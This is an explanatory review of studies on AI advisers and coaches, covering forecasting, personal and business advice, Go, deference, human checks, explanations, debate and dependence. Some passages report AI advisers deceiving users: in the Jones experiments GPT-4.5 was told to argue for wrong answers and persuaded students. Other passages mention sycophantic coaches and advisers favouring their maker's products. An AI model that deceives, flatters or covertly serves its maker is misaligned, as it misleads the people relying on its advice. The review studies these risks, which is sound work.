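Forecasts are a stricter test, since nobody knows the answer when the person asks for advice. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people in November 2023 to predict six end-of-year figures, such as a stock index, the number of commercial flights and the dollar-rouble exchange rate. Some had help from GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record. Others had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker model that refused to forecast.

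The good adviser reduced people's errors by 24% compared with the control group, and the bad one reduced them by 28%. This is odd, because when the researchers asked each adviser for its own forecasts, the good one was closer on all six questions. For example, its forecast of the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea was 20% too high, while the bad adviser's was 471% too high.

One question explains much of this result. It asked about bitcoin's hash rate, the number of calculations the bitcoin network's computers perform per second. In the units the question used, the right answer was in the hundreds of millions. Some participants seem to have given something like the price of a bitcoin in dollars, which was then in the tens of thousands. The typical forecast among people with the bad adviser was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, which made it much closer to the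 right answer. Without this question, the good adviser reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The researchers calculated these figures after seeing the data, and they aren't sure why the groups differed so much.

On the hash rate question, a user again did worse than the model. The good adviser's forecast was about half the true number, and anyone who had copied it would have beaten most of their group. Even without that question, the bad adviser's users did better than the good adviser's users on the stock index and flights questions.

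A bad adviser could help because many people had no idea how large the answers should be. A forecast of flights that is 46% too high is still useful to someone who might otherwise be wrong by a factor of ten. Talking through the numbers may have helped too. But every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people would have done without one. GPT-4 Turbo is also three years old, and the size of the improvement is weak evidence about current models. Rough advice probably still helps people who know almost nothing about a question, but it would be much less useful to the taxi driver, who has to choose between 11% and 15%.

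### When advice helps

Even advice better than a person's own judgement helps only if they give the AI the right facts, recognise that the advice is good and act on it.

The coach can help people supply the facts it needs. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between what patients say and what a model needs to know. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. A coach could do something similar by asking about a stiff neck before it answers a question about a headache, or about debts before it recommends stocks. These questions would bring in facts the model lacks, whereas those in BIT's trial asked people to reflect on what they already had in front of them.

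Recognising good advice takes some knowledge of the subject. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 medical students, in which those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases and those without one did so in 32.4%. For a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85% and zero. The students probably knew which findings to mention and could check whether a suggestion fitted them, which the public in the *Nature Medicine* trial mostly couldn't. This is a problem for the hope of cheap coaching for everyone, because people with no other adviser may often find it hardest to judge the advice.

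These experiments test whether people act on advice less than they test any other condition. The simulated savers follow every recommendation for 67 years, even during market crashes. The participants in the medical trial weren't ill, and those in BIT's trial had no meeting to hold. BIT says the choices people reported online are probably an upper limit on what they would really do.

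## What happens when people follow AI advice in their own lives

If the woman with the job offer takes a chatbot's advice and moves, no one can check her decision against a correct answer, because the better choice depends partly on what she values. She also can't try both options, so if she is unhappy in the new city a year later, she will never know whether she would have been unhappier at home.

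A randomised trial can measure the average effect of giving people advice, but people choose whether to follow it. Those who do may, for example, have already resolved to change something, so they could do better than those who ignore the advice even if it is useless.

### A British trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 adults, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2025, each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a 20-minute conversation with one of nine versions of GPT-4o. Eight versions discussed the participant's problem. They differed in whether the researchers had told the model to put safety first, whether they had told it to suggest specific actions, and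 whether it had the participant's demographic details and survey answers. The ninth version, the control, discussed the participant's hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported how they felt and whether they had followed the advice.

Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Much of the uptake therefore probably comes from things both groups shared, such as getting easy suggestions from a friendly chatbot or wanting to please the researchers. Only the remaining 16 points can be attributed to discussing a personal problem.

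Even those 16 points don't show that advice about personal problems is more convincing, because the model also made more suggestions about them. If people follow any one suggestion 20% of the time, 59% of those who get four suggestions will follow at least one, compared with 74% of those who get six.

Access to personal data raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, or about one more person in every 24. The other two instructions made no clear difference. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, personalised chatbots at first made people slightly less willing to act, so the effect may depend on how the chatbot uses the data. People followed advice about health more often than advice about careers, and were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them.

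Luettgau and colleagues had a model grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each person's main piece of advice was. Uptake stayed above 60% even in the higher grades, with no clear decline as the stakes rose, and was 62% among people with the most severe problems. This is worrying if it means that people aren't more careful when more is at stake. However, most participants brought fairly low-stakes problems, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions such as divorcing or resigning. The researchers also didn't randomly assign the stakes, and people with serious problems may have asked for different kinds of help.

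### Whether the advice made anyone happier

The researchers measured well-being by combining questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety, work and social life into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The versions with personal data did slightly better than those without it, but no better than the hobby group.

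People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 points more than people who didn't. This isn't good evidence that the advice worked, because followers in the hobby group improved by 0.17 points more than non-followers, and advice about a hobby is unlikely to have solved personal problems such as a troubled marriage. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion is good for people. Alternatively, people who are ready to make changes, or who like to give researchers positive answers, may report both following more advice and being happier.

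The hobby group is just as useful for judging harm. Between 6% and 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety, but the rate was about the same among people who had talked about hobbies. Without this comparison, critics could have blamed the chatbot's advice for all of these cases.

Because every group talked to GPT-4o, the trial can't show how people would have done with no chatbot, or if they had talked to a friend instead. It also measured well-being after only a few weeks, when even an excellent decision may not yet have improved someone's life. Three weeks after moving, the woman might still be unpacking and missing her partner.

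The trial's other limits are a single session, self-reported advice-following and an unusual safety filter. A second model, trained on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and counsellors, checked every reply, and GPT-4o had to rewrite the ones it flagged. Without the filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply, though the professionals often disagreed about which replies were harmful. The filter made the adviser somewhat safer than the GPT-4o the public was using. The trial also used a general sample, with no one in crisis, and did not test months of nightly conversations. Newer models may give better advice, but the uptake in the hobby group is a reason for caution about a high uptake figure for any model.

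### Why preference is not benefit

A quicker way to evaluate advice is to ask people who give advice for a living. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recruited 161 online workers with jobs in teaching, human resources, coaching, counselling and similar fields. The paper calls them experts but acknowledges that they may not technically be experts. They read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. Without knowing who had written them, they rated four replies to each post: the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

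The raters ranked advice from both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 above both human comments, and the gap widened when they imagined the person following the advice for several months. They rated GPT-4o slightly higher than GPT-5 on nearly every measure, although GPT-5 seemed a little less sycophantic.

Nobody followed any of this advice, so the raters were guessing at its long-term benefit. A plan to get up at five every morning can look excellent but be abandoned after four days. The raters may also have been responding to presentation. For the 25 posts in a second study, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top human comments averaged 113. After a model revised those human comments, they averaged 317 words, and a new group of raters put them first overall, though these raters expected more long-term benefit from GPT-4o's replies, which a model had also revised.

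Ratings like these can weed out plainly bad advice. They also suggest that a chatbot's replies compare well with free advice from strangers on the internet, a lower standard than a good human coach. Researchers can only find out whether an AI coach helps by waiting to see what its users do.

### Coaches built for the purpose

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, tested "Leon", a career coach that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Leon asks about a person's background, what energises them and what they want to prioritise, then helps them set three goals for the next month. A second group answered written questions on the same topics for at least 20 minutes, about as long as a conversation with Leon. A third group simply typed in their goals. Two weeks later, everyone rated their own progress:

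| Group | Progress, from 1 to 7 | How specific the goals were, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 3.02 | 0.75 |
| Written questions | 3.34 | 0.85 |
| Leon | 3.45 | 2.04 |

Leon's users made clearly more progress than people with no support (*d* = 0.33). They made only slightly more than people given the written questions (*d* = 0.08), and that difference could easily be due to chance. With just over 100 people in each group, Leon could be anywhere from slightly less effective than the written questions to more effective by about a third of a standard deviation. Straight after the session, though, people were much more satisfied with Leon than with the written questions (*d* = 0.52).

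Leon did make people feel more answerable for their goals, and those who felt answerable reported more progress. Schimpf and colleagues think this is the main thing a conversation offers that a form doesn't. But feeling answerable to a coach may also have led people to exaggerate their progress. The results come from 323 of the 517 people assigned to a group, because the others failed attention checks or didn't return.

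In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) used Apple Watches to avoid relying on self-report. Bloom is an app for people who want to exercise more. Its chatbot, Beebo, asks what they enjoy and what gets in the way, draws up a weekly plan with them, and changes the plan if it rains or they feel tired. A garden on the phone's lock screen grows as they complete the plan. In May and June 2025, the researchers gave 26 people the full app and 28 people a version without the language model, which kept the garden, the reminders and a menu for making plans.

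Over four weeks, the share of participants getting the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week doubled from 36% to 72%. But Beebo gave no clear advantage. Its users added about 690 fewer daily steps than the other group, although with so few participants the true difference could be close to zero or even slightly in Beebo's favour. The study also can't establish that the app itself caused the increase in activity, because everyone had volunteered to become more active and knew that researchers were watching.

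Beebo's users spent 5.6 times as long in the app, rated its advice more highly and became more convinced that their activity was good for them. Jörke and colleagues hope that such changes in attitude help people keep exercising, but a four-week study is too short to test this. Some users found Beebo too gentle, including one who felt that it was "talking me out of doing the work".

*GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes a coaching chatbot for university students that puts more emphasis on values. The chatbot, which runs on an OpenAI model, first asks students what matters to them in work, relationships, health and leisure, and how well they are living up to it. It then helps them turn a vague wish into a goal they can check. In one example, a student who wants less stress decides to play her guitar for ten minutes a day and to keep it near her bed. The system adds check-ins to the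 student's calendar and shows their progress on a dashboard.

Thirty students used the GROW chatbot for a week, with no control group. Most (87%) found it helpful for their goals, and about 70% ended with higher well-being scores than they started with. The timing makes it doubtful that GROW caused the improvement. Average scores fell slightly during the first four days, when students had to use it every day, and rose by about 0.45 points during the rest of the week, when use was optional and eight of the 30 stopped. Several students had midterm exams around then, which could easily have affected their scores more than a chatbot would. One student wanted GROW to ask more questions and complained that "It always agrees with me".

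### AI coaches against human coaches

*Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (2022) draws on two ten-month trials, one of human coaches and one of a chatbot. Both beat their own control groups by nearly the same margin. But participants were not randomly assigned between the human coaches and the chatbot, and the chatbot predates ChatGPT.

Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan (2025) tested this more directly in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*. They randomly referred 368 American adults with raised blood sugar to either a year of remote coaching by humans or an automated app. The app personalised notifications about food, weight and exercise using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions. It wasn't a chatbot. Participants succeeded if they lost enough weight,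 combined a smaller loss with regular exercise, or lowered their blood sugar enough.

After a year, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had succeeded. The researchers had decided in advance to call the app "noninferior" if they could rule out a shortfall of more than 15 percentage points, and they ruled out one of more than about 8 points. The 15-point margin was generous, because an app with a 17% success rate would have fallen within it despite succeeding only about half as often as the human coaches.

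Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) reports that 63.9% of the app group completed the programme, compared with 50.3% of the human group. More of the app group also started it (93.4% against 82.7%), probably because they didn't have to fit in with anyone's schedule. But they were no more likely to succeed. Assuming that everyone who succeeded had started the programme, 34% of starters succeeded with the app and 39% with human coaches. The human coaches may have helped more once people turned up, or the people willing to attend scheduled sessions may have been more determined.

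This trial is stronger than the chatbot studies because it lasted a year and measured weight and blood sugar. But everyone in it already had the same goal, while the woman with the job offer would first need to work out hers.

### Business advice in Kenya

Researchers can measure the effect of open-ended advice more easily when it goes to small businesses, because they can track sales and profits. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis and colleagues, reports an experiment that did this with 640 business owners in Kenya. From May to November 2023, half of them could ask a GPT-4 business adviser anything they liked over WhatsApp, while the other half got an online training guide. The experiment is too old to show how well current AI advises people, but it is still useful evidence of how people choose among an AI's suggestions.

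On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. It lowered results by nearly 10% among owners whose businesses were in the weaker half at the start. Among the stronger half, it may have raised them by more than 15%, although that gain is less certain. The researchers compared owners in each half with similar owners who had no adviser, so ordinary business ups and downs are unlikely to explain the difference.

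Both halves asked similar questions and got similar advice. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the weaker owners more often acted on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. A price cut, for example, could hurt them. A shop that buys soap for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 makes 20 on each bar, so if it cuts the price to 90, it has to sell twice as many bars to earn the same profit. The stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. A car wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and an internet café owner rented out gaming accessories.

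An average of zero can therefore hide harm to the people cheap advice is supposed to help. High uptake isn't a sign of success either, since a weak business would have done better to ignore the advice to cut prices. The British trial could have missed a similar split, because its well-being results don't separate people who choose well among suggestions from people who don't.

AI advisers with a narrower purpose might do better than general ones. Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, registered a trial in Kampala of a model customised to help entrepreneurs understand their customers and increase demand. An adviser could also ask about the business first and leave out suggestions that don't fit, but owners who don't keep accounts may not know their costs.

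## Superhuman advice that the user cannot check

The more successful business owners in Kenya could tell which of GPT-4's suggestions suited their shops. That skill would be less useful with a coach that advised better than any human, because neither the user nor a human expert could easily assess many of its best suggestions.

Advice is superhuman if it leads to better results, by the user's own standards, than the best human adviser's would. Superhuman test scores are not enough, since the chatbots in the *Nature Medicine* trial were very good at identifying conditions on their own but didn't help their users identify them. Superhuman persuasion isn't enough either. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people sided with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time, but the AI advisers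 could also talk people into wrong answers. People can also like advice that doesn't change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people made similar donations whether a language model, a human or nobody had advised them.

### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

Board games offer the clearest record of what happens when people meet a superhuman adviser. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They had KataGo, a superhuman Go program, choose its own move in each position, and then scored the player's move by how much worse it was:

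$$\text{quality} = 100 - (\text{win chance after KataGo's move} - \text{win chance after the player's move})$$

The quality of a Go player's move can be measured by comparing it with the move chosen by KataGo, a Go program. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the player loses three points out of 100 and scores 97. The quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points and moves that took a game into a sequence nobody had played before by about 1.1, small gains that add up over dozens of moves.

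About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too, so players had not simply memorised the programs' moves. There was no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, but it's hard to think of another cause that fits the timing. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found the same improvement in a separate analysis of 749,190 moves, with the largest gains early in the game, where players are least certain.

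AlphaGo's moves were poor teaching material by themselves. DeepMind published 50 games AlphaGo had played against itself, but professionals argued heatedly about the reasons for its moves. According to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), open-source programs that appeared in late 2017 were much more useful. A player could enter a game they had lost and see the program's suggested moves and its rating of each position. The program gave no reasons in words, but the player could try as many alternatives as they liked and see how the rating changed.

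Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach a program's ideas more directly. They searched inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, for patterns that human games lacked, then picked positions where those patterns mattered. In one position, the natural move is to put a bishop on a good square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which provokes a pawn move that weakens the opposing king's defences, and then retreats to the good square. A grandmaster who had missed this idea called it "clever" after seeing the calculations.

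Four grandmasters tried a set of these puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Together they got 13 of 52 right in the first set and 24 of 52 in the second. The study had only four players and no control group, and the second set may just have been easier. But the result suggests that experts can learn at least some superhuman ideas from a few good examples.

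### Why life advice is harder to learn from

Go players could learn because every game ends in a win or a loss within hours, and because a program could rate the moves they hadn't played. They were also already experts. Short-term forecasts share some of these features. If an adviser gives 200 forecasts about next month's prices and elections, anyone can score them a month later, though nobody can see what would have happened if people had made different choices.

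Careers, marriages and policies offer few ways to check advice. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice comes late, that job applications and business decisions depend on more than the advice, and that some disputes between people are never settled. A finance minister who cuts a tax sees what happens to one economy, once, while interest rates and oil prices are also changing. A woman deciding whether to accept a job offer can't enter "stay" and see a rating of her choice go up or down. A coach could show her such a rating, but it would be the coach's own guess, and no final score would ever correct it.

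*AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of learning from superhuman models, because they can now explain their actions in English. This should help where people can test the explanation. If a model explains that a move weakens the king, a chess player can look at the board and try to defend. But someone deciding whether to take a new job can't yet check a prediction that it will make them lonely.

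### The argument for deferring

If users can't learn to judge superhuman advice, perhaps they should follow it anyway. The argument has four premises:

1. The adviser is right more often than the user.
2. The user has good evidence of this.
3. The adviser pursues the user's aims.
4. Only the result matters.

If all four hold, the user should follow the advice even without understanding why it is right. People already treat pilots and surgeons roughly this way, and insisting on being convinced can lead to avoidable mistakes. Suppose a person gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right, the adviser gets 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32 questions out of 100, and the adviser will be right on 28 or 29 of those. A person who defers only when the reasons sound good will get some of those 28 or 29 wrong.

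Some correct advice has no short explanation. Suppose an AI coach that has followed up a million job changes advises a teacher to turn down a post at a school she likes. Of the 1,000 teachers most like her who took similar posts, 60% regretted it within a year, compared with 20% of teachers in general. The coach's forecast combines hundreds of weak signals, none convincing alone. Its advice would be worth heeding, even though any two-sentence reason it gave her would be partly made up.

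Suppose that another coach tells a man to put a £10,000 inheritance towards his student loan. This would save him nothing, because his repayments are a fixed share of his income, the government cancels whatever is left after 30 years, and he earns too little to repay the whole loan before then. But the advice sounds sensible, because the coach tells him that debt costs interest and that he will feel freer with less of it.

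From the conversation alone, the man has better reason to trust his coach than the teacher has to trust hers. To find out which coach is right, they would have to check the follow-up records in her case and the loan terms in his.

The coach is claimed to be more accurate on average, but the teacher has to decide about one school. She may have information that the coach lacks, for example that her sister lives next door to the school. It would be sensible to tell the coach. If it still advises against the post, she has much less reason to overrule it.

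The hardest premise to establish is that there is good evidence the coach is more accurate than human advisers. Suppose the best human careers adviser is right 70% of the time and the coach 80%. Researchers would need about 150 scored decisions to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if they already knew the human figure. One person makes too few career decisions to provide that evidence, so it would have to come from many users. That is feasible for goals that take weeks, such as getting a raise. For marriages, researchers would first have to decide what counts as being right, and then wait years for the results.

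A good record also doesn't show what an adviser's aims are. An adviser can be right about many small matters and still favour its maker's products when a lot of money is involved. People seem to be bad at telling mistakes from deliberate deception. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed some participants' AI adviser to argue for the wrong answer to each of the first four questions. Afterwards, these participants rated honest mistakes and deliberate misleading as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale).

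The last premise, that only the result matters, is plausible for phone contracts but much less so for marriages. The woman may want to make the decision herself, and she will have to explain it to her partner, who is about to leave his friends. "The coach is usually right" is a poor explanation to give him. A defender of deference can reply that these wishes are part of her standards, so a superhuman adviser would consider them and help her decide for herself. That seems right, but then the best advice for her wouldn't be to defer.

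### The hybrid confirmation tree

People can check an AI's answer against human judgement instead of deferring to it completely. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple way to do this for yes-or-no questions. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

Let *p* be the chance that a person is right and *m* the chance that the AI is right, and assume that everyone's errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

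$$\text{accuracy} = pm + p(1-m)p + (1-p)mp$$

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the tree is right 82.6% of the time (0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168). This is better than the AI alone or a majority vote of three people, which would be right 78.4% of the time. The tree needs only 1.38 people per question on average.

The advantage disappears as the AI improves:

| AI alone | Tree, with people right 70% of the time | AI's accuracy when it disagrees with the first person |
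|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 50% |
| 80% | 82.6% | 63% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 79% |
| 95% | 88.9% | 89% |
| 100% | 91.0% | 100% |

The last column shows why. The second person is right on 70% of the disputed questions, which is an improvement when the AI is right on only 63% of them but a loss when it is right on 89%. If each person is right 70% of the time, the tree stops helping once the AI is right on more than about 84.5% of all questions. Even with a perfect AI, the tree would be wrong on 9% of questions, because two mistaken people can outvote the AI.

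Real errors aren't independent, which lowers the tree's accuracy. Suppose the second person shares the first one's opinion on 30% of questions, perhaps because they trained at the same hospital. If the AI is 80% accurate, the tree's accuracy falls from 82.6% to 78.8%, below that of the AI alone. In six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, forecasts and criminal rearrest, Berger and colleagues found that the tree beat a three-person majority vote by between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points but did worse than the AI alone in all six.

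The tree does better against the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises and a person decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on ten datasets, and the tree was more accurate on every one, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the tree's second person, who hadn't committed to an answer, sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. But the tree was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people with an AI adviser kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AIs were right in 77% of cases.

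A coach's user can copy part of this by writing down an answer before opening the chat. The rest is harder to copy, because a friend who breaks the tie between the woman and her coach may apply his own priorities, while two doctors examining a mole are both answering the factual question of whether it is cancerous. The tree would work better for the factual parts of her decision, such as whether the contract requires her to repay her moving costs.

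### Reasons to keep a check that costs accuracy

If the AI is right 95% of the time, human checking of this kind adds about six mistakes per 100 questions, so it needs a justification other than accuracy. Berger and colleagues mention accountability, public trust, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These are good reasons for a hospital or a court, but they matter less to a private user, who bears the consequences whoever decides.

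A check also protects against a faulty AI. Suppose a bad update leaves the AI right only 30% of the time. The tree would still be right about 62% of the time, a gain of 32 points over the AI alone. But the check lowers accuracy by six points whenever the AI is working properly, so on accuracy alone it is worthwhile only if the AI is faulty more than about 16% of the time, and an AI that faulty would be a terrible product. The case for the check is much stronger if the faulty AI's mistakes are also more serious, for example if they lead people to stop taking a medicine.

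A developer could get most of this protection more easily by having people answer a small random sample of questions without seeing the AI's answers, and investigating if disagreement jumps. Everyone else would still get the AI's answer. In the example, the AI and the first person normally disagree on 32% of questions, and the bad update raises this to 58%. This check would catch a sudden fault, but not one that the AI has always had.

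People can also investigate disagreements instead of just voting on them. The 88.9% figure assumes that the second person is right on 70% of disputed questions. If they spent an afternoon reading the contract and phoning the firm, they might do much better. They would have to be right on 89% of disputed questions to match the AI.

### Scored track records

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn how far to trust an AI adviser. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Some of them then discussed five of the questions with an AI. With each student, it argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. The fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Half the students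 saw the correct answer after each discussion.

| AI's record on the first four questions | Persuaded on the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, there was no clear difference in persuasiveness between an adviser that had been wrong every time and one that had been right every time. With feedback, students learned to distrust the bad adviser. But when the good adviser was wrong, two-thirds gave up a correct answer in which they had been about 95% confident, because the AI had been right four times before. Knowing an adviser's track record therefore helps people reject bad advisers, but also makes them more likely to accept a good adviser's rare mistakes.

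The experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and the researchers told it to deceive people if necessary. A commercial coach shouldn't do that. The percentages may not carry over to newer models, but the need for feedback probably will, because it concerns how people learn.

Developers could make a coach easier to score by having it attach dated forecasts to its advice. If it recommends a move, it might add that the user's partner has a 70% chance of finding work within six months. Across thousands of users, forecasts like that should come true about 70% of the time. A good score would be evidence that the coach predicts consequences well, but not that it gave the right weight to the friends the partner would leave behind.

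### Explanations

Most chatbots explain their advice without being asked, so it matters whether explanations help people reject bad advice. Recent experiments mostly suggest that they don't. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people used predictions from GPT-4o to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned above a certain amount. Written explanations led people to follow both right and wrong predictions more often, and left their accuracy about the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

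*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studies people who can't check the answer. High-school graduates saw problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
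| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

One-sided arguments mainly made people accept answers more often. Arguments on both sides look best, since people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation. But each group had only 25 people, who together judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could be due to chance.

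*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is an exception. It tested people on questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. With explanations from a language model, they corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, up from 27.5%, and followed its right answers more often. This is probably because everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page, so a reader who can't solve it may still notice when a step in the explanation contradicts the text. The entrance-exam problems, by contrast, required physics and chemistry that the participants didn't know.

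So explanations probably help when checking a reason is easier than finding the answer and the user has what they need to check it. For example, if the coach told the man with the student loan "this assumes that you will eventually repay the loan in full", he could look up his balance and see that he won't. Links to sources help in the same way, but only if people follow them, and *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people in earlier studies did.

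When users can't check an AI's reasons, a conversation with it can mislead them more than a short statement of its answer. On the last question in Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the AI argued for a wrong answer and persuaded 42% of the students who could talk to it, compared with 17% of those who saw a one-line message giving the same answer.

### A second adviser on the other side

A user who can't assess a single argument may still be able to compare two opposing ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known science and technology, such as whether supersonic passenger flight ever became an established market. People chose between the statements before and after reading the debate, and the share who were right rose from 41.3%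 to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one of the statements and answered questions, accuracy showed no clear change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

This is encouraging but less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would give 50%. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. The two groups ended nine points apart, and with fewer than 100 people in each, that gap could be due to chance. The best result came from combining several people's votes after a debate and giving more weight to confident people, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

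*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than a single AI adviser, in this case on claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, the single adviser raised confidence about twice as much as the debate. So even when a second adviser doesn't correct a mistake, it may leave people less sure of it than a single adviser would.

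The woman could try this in ten minutes by asking one chat to make the best case for moving and another to make the best case for staying. The second might mention the repayment clause, which the first might leave out because it weakens the case for moving. If both chats use the same model, they may miss the same thing. A model from another company might catch it, and so might someone who has worked at the firm.

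## Dependence on an AI adviser

When the woman with the job offer has two chats argue about her move, she is using AI. If one chat mentions the repayment clause and she stays because of that clause, she is also relying on the chat's advice, since it affected her decision. If the chat's reasons don't convince her but she stays because it is usually right, she is deferring to it. And if she tells it to choose for her, she is delegating the decision. She could do any of these without being dependent. People are dependent on an adviser if they decide worse, or feel unable to decide, once the adviser is gone.

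### Taking the adviser away

The natural test for dependence is to take the adviser away and see how well the person decides alone, but it is less obvious what to compare the result with. Suppose someone gets 60 of 100 everyday judgements right alone and 80 with a coach, and the company shuts the coach down after a year. If they then get only 50 right, their judgement has got worse. If they get 60, it is as good as before, but they may have missed out on improvement, because similar people who spent the year deciding alone might have reached 68.

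In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) calls the immediate drop in performance when people lose access to AI a "tool-removal cost", and warns that it measures neither lost skill nor psychological dependence. If someone's score falls from 80 to 60 without the coach, that shows only that the coach was useful. To measure the lasting effects of AI use, Trattner would test people on new problems after a delay and compare them with people randomly assigned to practise without AI. The paper is about fact-checking, but the design would suit studies of coaches too. Researchers would also have to ask people whether they feel able to decide without the coach, since someone might decide as well as ever and still feel unable to.

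Without a calculator, most adults would do long division slowly and often wrongly, and probably worse than if they had kept practising. A driver who has followed satellite navigation to the same office for a year may get lost when the phone dies.

People usually value a spouse's advice without depending on it. A husband whose wife is away for a week may miss her opinion and handle a dispute at work a little worse, but he can still handle it. He would be dependent on her if he couldn't answer an invitation from his sister until his wife got home.

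Someone who consults a coach before every message is dependent on it only if they cope badly without it. Suppose two people each consult it on 30 messages a day, and it goes offline for a weekend. One replies to everyone, slightly more clumsily than usual. The other, who is dependent, leaves six friends without an answer and lies awake worrying about a seventh.

### Whether dependence does harm

The argument that dependence is harmful rests on three claims: people's unaided judgement weakens, they will still need it, and they don't notice they are losing it.

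Using an AI adviser doesn't necessarily weaken a person's judgement. Go players got better by studying with programs stronger than they were, and someone who has always chosen badly has little good judgement to lose. Experiments can test whether judgement weakens, and the answer seems to depend on how people use the AI.

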